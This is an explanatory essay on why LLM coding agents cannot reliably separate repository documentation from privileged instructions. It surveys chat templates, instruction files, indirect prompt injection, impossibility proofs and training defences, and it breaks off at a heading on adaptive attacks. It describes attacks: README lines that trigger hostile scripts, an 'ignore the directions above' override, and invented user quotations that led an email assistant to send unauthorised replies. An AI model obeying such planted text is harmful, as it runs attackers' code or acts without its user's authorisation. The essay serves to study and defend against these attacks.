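# Why LLM agents cannot reliably tell documentation from privileged instructions

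## How repository text reaches a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that carries out software tasks described in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. It is built around a large language model (LLM), a statistical model, trained on text, that produces a continuation of the passage it is given. The model cannot open files or run commands by itself, so software called the harness does this and returns the results to the model as text. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are widely used coding agents, and "the agent" means the model and the harness together.

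Coding agents work in repositories, which hold a project's code and its change history. Repositories also contain a good deal of prose, much of it written as instructions, such as "install this package" or "run that test." The agent receives other instructions from its user and from its operator, the company or person who deploys it and sets its rules. An instruction from someone entitled to direct the agent, such as a user or operator, is a privileged instruction. LLM agents do not reliably distinguish privileged instructions from the others they read, and the difficulty begins with how text reaches the model.

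### The agent loop

Coding agents work in a cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex. The harness places the user's request in a longer text, the prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a fragment of text. The model produces new tokens, and the software turns them back into text. The result is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

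Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, a security study of twelve harnesses, write the loop as two equations:

T_i = M(C_i; 𝒯)

C_{i+1} = C_i ∪ exec(T_i; E)

C_i is the context at round i, which is all the text the model receives for its next step. M is the model, 𝒯 is the set of available tools, and T_i is the model's selection from them. The term exec(T_i; E) is the output of running those tools in the environment E, which for a coding agent is mostly the user's machine. The union sign is a slight simplification, because the context is ordered and new output goes at the end.

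Codex sends the whole conversation with every query, adding new text to the end of the previous prompt. A line from a file opened in round 3 is therefore still in the input in round 40, unless the conversation has been compacted. The harness compacts, or shortens, the conversation when it approaches the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. In an early version of Codex, the model did this by writing a summary. A line from a file could survive in that summary as a paraphrase, perhaps with nothing to show which file it came from.

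### Messages, roles and special tokens

The harness sends a list of messages, each with a role, which is a label meant to show the message's source and authority. Bolin lists four roles for the initial prompt in Codex, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant (for the model's own output). OpenAI's reference page on its "harmony" response format adds a fifth, tool, below the others, for the output of tool calls. Anthropic and Google use four roles under slightly different names. Models are trained to prefer the higher role when instructions conflict, a rule known as the instruction hierarchy. The chain of command in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is one version of this rule.

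A language model cannot take in a list of messages, however. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models still only continue a sequence of tokens. A chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with the model, converts the list into that sequence. Templates are conventions, and they vary even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model, but Mistral's template encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr's puts a marker naming the speaker before every message. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers.

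If the markers were ordinary text, anyone could type them. A web page could include the characters that open a user's message, and the result in the sequence would be identical to a message from the user. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is for modern templates to mark boundaries with special tokens, reserved vocabulary entries that only the template can insert. If the same characters appear inside a message, the tokenizer splits them into several ordinary tokens. In a common format, each message consists of an opening special token, an ordinary word such as "user" or "tool" that gives the role, the text, and a closing special token.

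In principle, a model can recover the role of any passage by going back to the nearest special token and reading the word after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer (the type of network behind current LLMs) could do this with only two layers, but their experiments suggest that trained models don't work this way. Even a model that did so without error would learn only which label the harness had attached. Special tokens mark the boundaries between messages and carry no information about who wrote the text inside.

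### Operator policy, instruction files and documentation

Operator policy consists of the rules set by whoever runs the agent, either the vendor or an employer who deploys the vendor's product. Most of it enters the context before the user types anything. In Codex, the vendor's base instructions come with the program, though a user can replace them with another file through the configuration. OpenAI's server adds a system message. The harness then adds a developer-role message that describes the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands run), lists the writable folders and specifies when the agent should ask before running a command. In Claude Code, an administrator can install an organisation-wide instruction file that individual users cannot exclude. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes this file from managed settings, which block particular commands or paths regardless of what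 the model outputs. The file influences the model's behaviour but does not enforce anything.

People write instruction files to direct coding agents and keep them in the repository. Many agents share one format for these files, AGENTS.md, whose maintainers call it a README for agents and count more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. The file is ordinary Markdown with no required fields. According to *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026), it usually covers where the relevant code lives, which commands to run, which files need special handling and what must be true before a change is complete. If two AGENTS.md files conflict, the one nearest to the edited code takes precedence under the format's rules, and an explicit request from the user overrides them all. Agents are expected to run the test commands listed in these files.

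A harness usually loads these files automatically. Claude Code looks for files named CLAUDE.md, starting in the folder where the user launched it and moving up through the parent folders, and adds every one it finds to the context. It loads files in subfolders later, when the agent reads something nearby. According to an Anthropic support page, the text arrives in a user message immediately after the system prompt, not in the system prompt itself. Codex gathers what Bolin calls "user instructions" from several sources into a message with the user role, and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* places the contents of AGENTS.md above the user's own request. The twelve harnesses that Li and colleagues examined do not all follow the same practice.

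A README file, usually the front page of a repository, documents what the software does, how to install it and how to contribute. It normally enters the context because the model makes a tool call to read it. In Bolin's worked example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to the README, so the model prints the file and receives the text as the tool call's output. The excerpt begins with a command for installing Codex, which brings a setup step into the context even though the agent opened the file to add a diagram.

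*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analyses 557 recorded sessions and identifies 3,033 interactions in which an agent read, searched for, edited or created documentation, broadly defined. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these interactions, classical technical documentation for 10.6%, and the agents' own working notes for about a quarter. The figures combine reading with writing, and nobody manually checked the classifier that sorted the files. They also exclude whatever a harness loads at the start of a session, so they understate how much instruction-file text the models received. Agents initiated 70.2% of the interactions themselves, and only 7.5% followed a failure.

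Whether a file counts as instructions or documentation depends on file names and settings. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, and Anthropic's example imports the project's README, so the README's full text loads at launch along with the instructions. The AGENTS.md maintainers tell projects with existing agent documentation to migrate by renaming the file. A line that somebody wrote years ago for human contributors can therefore become part of an agent's standing instructions without anyone editing it.

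### One sentence in four places

A coding agent might read the sentence "Run scripts/check.sh before opening a pull request." A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project. The file scripts/check.sh contains shell commands, typically ones that run the tests and check the code's formatting. If the agent follows the sentence, whatever commands the file contains will run with the permissions the harness allows. The sentence could reach the model by any of four routes.

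| Where the sentence stands | Who may have written it | How it enters the context | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor or another operator | The harness sends it at the start of the session | System |
| User message | The person at the keyboard | The user types it during the session | User |
| AGENTS.md | Anyone whose change the project accepted | The harness loads the file automatically | User, in Codex |
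| README | Anyone whose change the project accepted | The model calls for the file and the harness returns its text | Tool output |

Li and colleagues describe each source of context by its content, role and scope, written (s, ρ, σ). The scope records whether the source applies to all of a user's projects, to one project or to a single session. The four rows have the same content between the boundary markers but differ in role and scope. None of the three properties records who wrote the text, so the role has to stand in for the author, and it is only as reliable for this purpose as the harness's rules for assigning it.

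The last two rows show that a line's label can have little to do with who wrote or approved it. If one contributor added the same line to AGENTS.md and the README, and one maintainer approved both changes, Codex would still deliver the AGENTS.md copy as a user message and the README copy as tool output. Two README lines with the same label can also come from very different sources, such as the project's founder and a stranger whose contribution nobody read closely. A README may even belong to a third-party package copied into the project. Gao and Chen flagged such files separately because an agent may read them even though they don't belong to the repository.

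Version-control software keeps much of this history, including who changed which line and when, but little of it enters the context with the text. In Bolin's example, the item that returns the README has three fields: its type, an identifier that links it to the tool call, and the output. The file's name comes from the earlier call. An agent could run more commands to look up who wrote a line, but it would still need a way to determine whether that author had the right to direct it.

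### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can exploit this arrangement through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material an agent will read while doing someone else's task. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the older and broader term, prompt injection, for a trick that Riley Goodside had demonstrated the day before. OpenAI's GPT-3 model was given a prompt to translate a piece of text that contained an order to ignore the directions above, and the model carried out the order. Developers were joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string, and Willison compared the result to SQL injection, a long-known attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Willison (2025) later credited the Twitter user @himbodhisattva with coining the term on 13 May 2022, four months before he used it.

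Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form of attack, the attacker plants text where an application is likely to retrieve it during another person's session. Earlier discussion had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion engines. They listed web pages, emails, code imported from repositories, and documentation files as possible carriers. They attributed the problem to retrieval, which "blurs the line between data and instructions".

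The README copy of the check.sh sentence is a useful note to contributors if the script runs the project's tests, but it is an injection if the person who added it also wrote the script to send the user's passwords elsewhere. Unlike the order in the translation example, the sentence contains no instruction to ignore anything. An agent that ignored every line like it would have trouble building many projects.

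The model cannot use wording to tell which of the four sentences it must obey, because the wording is the same each time. The label is some help if the harness attached the right one and the model gives it the right weight. The file's history might settle the matter, but it is mostly outside the context. A sentence's authority can also change during a session. When a user types "follow the README", the sentence in that file gains authority it did not have before, even though its wording and label stay the same.

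## The view that language carries no mark of authority

Some security researchers hold that LLM agents cannot reliably tell documentation from privileged instructions because of a fault in their design, so blocking individual attacks will not remove the weakness. Their argument concerns an agent's principals, the people entitled to direct it.

1. The model receives rules, requests and documentation as one sequence of tokens.
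2. Authority is a relation between whoever issued an instruction and the agent's principals. It is not a property of the sentence.
3. The same sentence can be policy in one place, advice in another and an attack in a third.
4. The wording of a sentence therefore cannot settle whether the agent should obey it.

A note that reads "the office closes at noon" has authority if the manager posted it, but not if a visitor did. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) make the same point about agents in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, arguing that whether an action is authorised depends on the deployment and can't be determined from the text. Safety training teaches models to refuse openly malicious orders, but attackers usually write something that resembles an internal note or a clarification, and the model has nothing to check it against.

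### The same sentence in two repositories

A short calculation makes the conclusion exact. Suppose that a harmless repository and a hostile one both contain the sentence "Run scripts/check.sh before opening a pull request." A detector that receives only this sentence flags it as an attack with some probability p. The input is the same both times, so p is too. The detector's false-alarm rate, on the harmless repository, is p, and its miss rate, on the hostile one, is 1 − p. Whatever the detector,

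miss rate + false-alarm rate = (1 − p) + p = 1.

A detector that flags the sentence 90% of the time catches 90% of attacks but also blocks 90% of the harmless repositories that contain it, which is no better than flagging at random at the same rate. Better training can change how often the detector flags the sentence, but the percentage of attacks missed and the percentage of harmless repositories blocked will still add up to 100. If hostile repositories are rare, a detector makes the fewest errors by never flagging the sentence. With 10 hostile repositories among 1,000, never flagging produces 10 errors and always flagging produces 990, but never flagging misses every attack.

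Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a broader version. They compare two states of the world. In w⁺ an action a is appropriate. In w⁻ it is inappropriate, but an attacker has produced the same appearances. O(w) is everything the agent observes before it decides, including its history, its memory, tool outputs and the results of any checks, and π(o, a) is the probability that it performs a after observing o. If O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), then

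π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1.

The agent's chance of carrying out the attack, its chance of blocking the legitimate action, or both must be at least one half. The proof doesn't rely on any facts about neural networks, so it would apply equally to a human assistant.

The calculation applies only when the two observations match. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim that every deployment has such a pair, and they note that further verification can tell the two states apart. An agent that opens check.sh before running it will often find different code in the two repositories, and then the calculated limit no longer applies. To prevent this, the attacker would also have to make the script look harmless. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that the ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts and each method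 of verification covers only some of them.

Existing detectors can perform poorly long before this limit applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two versions in each pair differing by a single clause. One version claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had authorisation to reply, which the user had not given. The other said only that an automated reply would be fine. They tested whether two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a classifier for prompt injections, could tell the emails apart. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless text. Guessing would score 0.5.

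The wording differed in those pairs, so the calculation did not make the failure inevitable. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) traces a similar failure to the features that classifiers respond to. Prompt Guard 2's score rose and fell with the harmfulness of the injected request, and it gave harmlessly worded injections attack probabilities below 0.05.

A detector can also use information beyond the sentence, like the one Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) built in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, which uses the surrounding text and the user's query. The sentence-only limit does not apply to it, although the broader theorem still applies wherever the context and the query match too. Context does not always help, however. In *Confidently Wrong*, another classifier's score for one instruction fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when the instruction was placed inside an ordinary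 document, while meaningless padding raised the score.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison's comparison with SQL injection suggests a remedy, because web developers have largely solved that problem. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous for this reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

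A website that looks up customers by name might build each query by pasting the visitor's text into a line of SQL, the language programs use to give commands to databases. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the name apart. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure before it inserts the visitor's text. The database then only compares that text with the names on file, even if the text contains SQL.

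A chat template is a little like a parameterised SQL query, since its special tokens keep each message in its own slot. But a database can compare a value without interpreting it as a command, whereas a model computes its next token from the whole sequence, including the README. The README also has to influence the agent's behaviour to be of any use. David C writes that an LLM makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking certain passages as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C expects such measures to reduce the risk, but sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

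The post instead proposes a comparison with the confused deputy, security engineers' term for a program that a requester tricks into using privileges the requester lacks. For example, a print service with access to every file on a server might print a confidential document for someone who isn't allowed to open it. The usual fix is to check each request against the requester's own permissions.

An agent's model does not receive its instructions as separate requests with verified senders. In a post that calls LLMs "inherently confusable", David C argues that the usual fix cannot be applied inside the model. He recommends limiting what a confused model can do, and an LLM may not suit a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

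Sending data and commands through the same channel caused security problems long before LLMs. Bruce Schneier's essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) gives an example from the 1960s, when anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. This worked because the network carried voices and switching commands on the same channel. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel.

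Schneier argues that nobody can separate the data and control paths in an LLM as AT&T did in its telephone network, because an LLM's usefulness comes from letting data affect what it does. He nevertheless ends his essay expecting that some researcher will eventually separate them. The telephone story explains why blocking individual attacks leaves the general weakness in place, but it doesn't show that the weakness is permanent, since AT&T eventually fixed the one in its network.

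### From the wording to the model

The four steps prove that wording alone cannot establish authority, and people face the same limit. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. No clerk would hand over the money. A manager might use much the same words, but the clerk knows that this request came from a customer.

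Even if the wording of a text cannot show whether it has authority, a model may still be able to tell from the role labels that the harness attaches. The argument therefore holds only if those labels, and any other record of the text's origin, are absent, ignored or wrong. All three happen. The context seldom records who wrote a line of a README. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the models it tested often followed the style of a passage over its label. And a README that a CLAUDE.md file imports can arrive under the same label as the user's own request. But these are facts about particular models and harnesses, not about language, so developers could change them.

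In a second experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian exploited the lack of any record of where text came from. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make an email assistant send a reply that its user had not authorised, and it revised them according to the assistant's reactions. It had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. The most common strategy was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original, untuned emails. In one case, the assistant's reasoning treated the invented quotation as something the user had "explicitly stated", although nothing it had received could confirm whether the user wrote it.

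Even if every label were correct and the model always respected it, the labels would not distinguish the two repositories, because the check.sh sentence would arrive as tool output from both. A rule against acting on any instruction in tool output would stop the attack, but it would also block the harmless repository's advice, which is one end of the trade-off in the calculation.

Discussions of prompt injection often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the text contains no boundary, that current models don't enforce one, and that no model could. The first claim is true of the text within a message but false of the full sequence, which special tokens divide into messages.

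Whether current models enforce a boundary depends on what "enforce" means. In security it usually means that a rule holds for every input, and David C is right that LLMs offer no such guarantee. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reported that none of nine models had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Prompt engineering, prompt optimisation and fine-tuning all failed to produce models that did so reliably and stayed highly useful. Those models are now old, and the findings do not cover later training methods.

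Even without a guarantee, models may respond to authority much of the time. In the paired-email study, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply more than 97% of the time when the user had authorised replies. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, it replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that claimed authorisation. Both rates should have been zero, so this is poor security. But the user's request had a large effect, so the model cannot have been responding to the email's wording alone.

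### Published impossibility results

Several papers from 2026 offer proofs that no model could enforce a boundary. Bhattarai and Vu consider a system in which trusted and untrusted text share one token stream, and only token content and the model's internal computation decide what counts as a command. They argue that some text written by an attacker will then have a non-zero probability of passing as an instruction. They only sketch a proof, and the sketch assumes the main point, that attackers can forge any distinction a model learns from content. A non-zero probability is also a weak result, because an LLM that samples its output gives some probability to almost anything. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that training alone cannot provide a deterministic guarantee, not that attackers will compromise every system.

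Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go into more detail. A standard model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and "run" gets the same embedding in a system prompt and in a README. Pant and colleagues ask how well anyone could guess, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the smallest possible error is

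P = ½(1 − TV).

The total variation distance (TV) is 1 if the two sources never produce the same representation and 0 if they produce the same representations with the same frequencies. Perfect recognition therefore requires that the two sources have no representations in common.

The embeddings of individual tokens in trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap continues in a model's later layers, but those layers combine each token with its surroundings, including the role marker. A network could in principle use the marker to represent untrusted words differently. They reject this possibility because attackers can type role markers themselves, which is true of plain-text delimiters but not of reserved special tokens.

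The rest of their proof concerns a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control. If two untrusted texts u and u′ mean the same thing, the model must make the same decisions about refusals, tool use and memory after either. In simplified notation,

u ≡ u′ ⟹ Y(s‖u) = Y(s‖u′),

where s is the trusted instruction and Y gives the probabilities of those decisions. There are endless ways to phrase or encode one meaning, and training covers a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on that finite set cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the rest, and this part of the argument is sound. The proof then concludes that the property fails, which doesn't follow, since a model may behave correctly on cases that nobody has checked. Published attacks do show such failures, but only in the models that researchers attacked.

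The property also does not depend on authority, so a model that obeyed every README, however its author phrased the instructions, would satisfy the definition. The theorem does not show how often attacks succeed. In Pant and colleagues' small test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, programs that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. They prove that no wrapper can at once be continuous (giving similar prompts similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe. Their proof treats prompts as points in a connected space, each with a danger score that varies smoothly, and counts a prompt as safe if its score is below a threshold. The wrapper leaves safe prompts just inside the border unchanged. Continuity then forces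 it to leave some prompt on the border unchanged too, and that output is not safe because its score equals the threshold.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the mathematics with Lean, a computer proof assistant, so the doubts are about the theorem's scope. As they acknowledge, it does not cover training, changes to the model's architecture, human review, or a classifier that blocks a prompt outright. The theorem also assumes that a prompt's text determines how dangerous it is, which is not true of the check.sh sentence.

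*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and five other organisations, makes the weaker conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Its evidence is that attackers have repeatedly broken earlier defences. This is good reason to distrust the next such defence, but it does not prove that a reliable one is impossible.

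Pant and colleagues exclude several designs from their theorem, including models that process trusted and untrusted text through separate encoders and models whose attention mechanism keeps untrusted text out of control decisions. They also exclude *ASIDE* (2025), which rotates the embeddings of data so that "run" in a README has a different embedding from "run" in an instruction. Models with this change achieved better separation scores even without dedicated safety training, but better scores do not guarantee reliable separation. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a transformer that treats the origin of text as a separate signal. The published theorems do not rule out designs like these, so it remains unproven that no model could reliably tell documentation from privileged instructions.

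Such designs may not be enough, because an agent that knows where a text came from may still not know what to do with it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. A perfect origin signal would mark the whole email as outside data, but the agent would still need to find out whether the department head had approved the refund. If it disregarded everything marked as data, it would ignore genuine approvals along with false ones.

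## The view that models can be trained to respect marked sources

Because the harness fetches files such as READMEs, it can track their source without relying on their wording. It can also distinguish the operator's text from the user's, and mark each passage with special tokens that an outsider cannot type. Researchers who favour training accept that a sentence's wording doesn't establish its authority, but they argue that the model also receives these marks and can learn to give them more weight than the wording.

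*The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), compared the LLMs of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Operating systems dealt with that danger by giving programs different privileges, and the paper proposed an instruction hierarchy that would do the same for messages.

Proponents hope that a model trained to respect the mark will also resist new attacks, which a model that has only memorised common ones will miss. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a web page as tool output can ignore the commands in it however an attacker phrases them.

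Models learn some respect for marked sources without deliberate training. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a security study of harnesses, modern training text consists largely of conversations divided into roles, in which the assistant almost always obeys the system prompt. Developers then reinforce the habit on purpose. This makes wrong labels more dangerous, because a model that has learned to trust privileged text will also trust text that a harness has marked as privileged by mistake.

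### Instruction-hierarchy training

Wallace and colleagues wanted models to follow instructions below the system message when they fit the goals of higher-level instructions. They called such instructions aligned, and called those that oppose the higher-level goals or are unrelated to them misaligned. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not sell the customer a car for a dollar.

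Wallace and colleagues generated training examples of aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, an LLM wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. The researchers spread the parts over different message levels and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level text, or to refuse where that was impossible.

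To create indirect prompt injections, Wallace and colleagues trained another LLM to insert instructions into web search results. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding this attacker for misleading the target model. They then further trained, or fine-tuned, GPT-3.5 Turbo on the new examples.

The model trained on examples of the instruction hierarchy was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system message than a model fine-tuned without those examples. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of its training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. A system message that merely described the hierarchy helped much less. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful adversaries.

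The training was also stricter about documentation than the theory behind it. In theory, Wallace and colleagues counted a web page's "click here for the score" as an aligned instruction when the user wanted the score, but during training they treated every instruction in browsing results or tool output as misaligned and left a finer rule to future work. A coding agent with only this training would have learned to ignore the README's build command as well as the attacks.

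Later work has added levels to the hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels, which form ten pairs that can conflict. Its training penalty increases with the severity of the violation, so the penalty is larger when a tool output overrides the platform's safety rules than when two low levels conflict.

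### OpenAI's rules for files and tool outputs

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) sets out the behaviour OpenAI trains its models towards. It has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Below them is a category called "No Authority", which covers tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message. The model should ignore instructions in this category unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them.

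The first Model Spec already treated file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data, and said the model must take any instructions in them as information, in a passage thezvi quotes approvingly in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the levels of authority in their summary of the August 2026 revision.

Under these rules, a README that the agent opens has no authority of its own, but the agent can still use it as information. If the user asks the agent to build the project and the README gives a build command, the agent can run that command because the user wanted a build. Supporters of training can therefore answer the complaint that a model which respects labels must ignore all documentation. This reasoning works less well for a step the user may never have thought of, such as running check.sh before a pull request.

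Source labels help less when a user delegates authority to a source. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered to include directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should stop and ask the user to confirm, but the label cannot lead it to do so, because the user delegated authority to the page. The assistant has to notice that an IT department would be unlikely to want such changes. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI generally advises asking before taking any potentially harmful action, and it acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

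### Training against an attacker that adapts

OpenAI researchers published a newer training method in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, begin with a formula for the hierarchy. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting from the highest role down. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

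Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for the word "kiwi" to be included. The model should give a response that satisfies both. If a tool output then contains an instruction to write plain prose, no response can satisfy all three, so the model should still return JSON with "kiwi" in it. The formula gives tool output more authority than the Model Spec does, because the model follows any lower-level instruction that is compatible with the higher ones. The model would therefore follow a harmful README step if it conflicted with no higher instruction.

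Guo and colleagues wanted to train this behaviour without teaching something else by accident. They chose easy tasks because a model might fail a harder one through lack of ability, not because it obeyed the wrong message. They graded each response with a short Python program because an LLM judge can make mistakes that the model learns to exploit. Some tasks contained a password that was explicitly not confidential, and refusing to reveal it counted as a failure, because a model can otherwise score well on secrecy by refusing every question about passwords.

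During training, a second LLM without safety guardrails wrote each attack as the lower-level message, tested it on the current version of the model, and used the grade to revise it, up to a set number of tries. The attacks became harder as the model improved.

GPT-5-Mini's average score over 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, which included attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, resistance rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%. Both sets of attacks were static, so nobody had tuned them against the new model.

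The training lowered the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, in ordinary chat comparisons from 71% to 66%, and lowered a score meant to reflect users' preferences from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues also repeated the training without the tasks that penalise needless refusal. The resulting model was slightly more robust, at 95.7%, and would have looked better if only robustness were reported, but its score for avoiding needless refusals was 83.1%, down from 95.0%.

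### Separate channels for prompt and data

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the hierarchy of roles with two channels, one for the prompt and one for the data. Before the input reaches the model, a program separates the channels with reserved delimiters and removes any copies of those delimiters from the data. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on examples with an instruction planted in the data channel, where the correct response follows the prompt and ignores the planted instruction.

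SecAlign, a successor, uses preference training. Each example pairs a response to the user's instruction with a response to the planted one, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign (2025) applies this approach to models that can be used in agents.

Wallace and colleagues contrasted StruQ, which teaches a model to ignore all instructions in the data channel, with their own hierarchy training, which lets the model follow compatible ones. StruQ's stricter rule suits a program that only summarises documents, but not an agent that has to follow a README's build steps.

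### Marking every token

A role marker stands at the start of a message, and a README may run for thousands of tokens after it. Some researchers have therefore attached the mark to every token. In Instructional Segment Embedding, a 2024 proposal by Tong Wu and colleagues, the model learns one extra list of numbers for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role:

input = embedding(token) + embedding(role).

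When the software adds a role embedding to each token, "run" in a system message and "run" in a tool output enter the network as different numbers. An attacker can choose the words in a README but not the role embedding the software adds to them.

*ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of data instead. The method takes the numbers in an embedding two at a time and turns each pair through 90 degrees, so that

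(a, b) becomes (−b, a).

If an embedding had only two numbers, and "run" were (3, 1) in an instruction, it would be (−1, 3) in data. The two vectors have the same length and are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Distances among the data tokens don't change, so the rotation preserves the relations between words. Unlike the added role embedding, the rotation is fixed, so it gives the model no extra numbers to learn. The model still needs fine-tuning to use the difference between the two versions.

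These methods prevent the mark from being lost at the input, but the network still has to use it correctly in later layers. They also cannot correct a harness's mistake, such as labelling an imported README as instructions. Other designs put gaps between the positions of different messages or process each role in its own stream. Edelman and colleagues note that the studies of role embeddings, gaps and separate streams report better resistance but do not test forged special tokens, which are ordinary text that imitates the boundary markers.

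### Measuring separation

Egor Zverev and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how far a model treats the two differently. Take an instruction s, a piece of data d, and a short extra instruction x, called the probe. Give the model the probe once as part of the data and once as part of the instruction, and compare the results:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ].

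Here g gives the model's probabilities for its possible outputs, D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that ignored the probe's position would give the same probabilities both times and score zero.

Nobody can observe all of a commercial model's probabilities, so Zverev and colleagues also defined a version that needs only the text of the outputs. Each probe has a witness, a word that will appear in the output if the model carries out the probe and is unlikely to appear otherwise. A probe might ask for the capital of France, with "Paris" as its witness. If y_I is the output with the probe in the instruction and y_D the output with the probe in the data, then

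score = (number of examples with w in y_I but not in y_D) ÷ (number of examples with w in y_I).

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 probes when they are part of the instruction, and 270 of those 900 when they are part of the data. It leaves the other 630 unanswered in the data, so its separation score is 630 ÷ 900, or 70%. Zverev and colleagues separately report the share of probes answered in the instruction, here 90%, as utility, because a model that answered very few probes anywhere could still have a high separation score.

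The measure suits a method such as ASIDE. It is less suited to judging security, because the probes are harmless requests that nobody has adapted to the model. The score also does not measure whether following the data was the right decision, so an agent that ran a useful command from a README without being asked would lose points.

### Adaptive attacks

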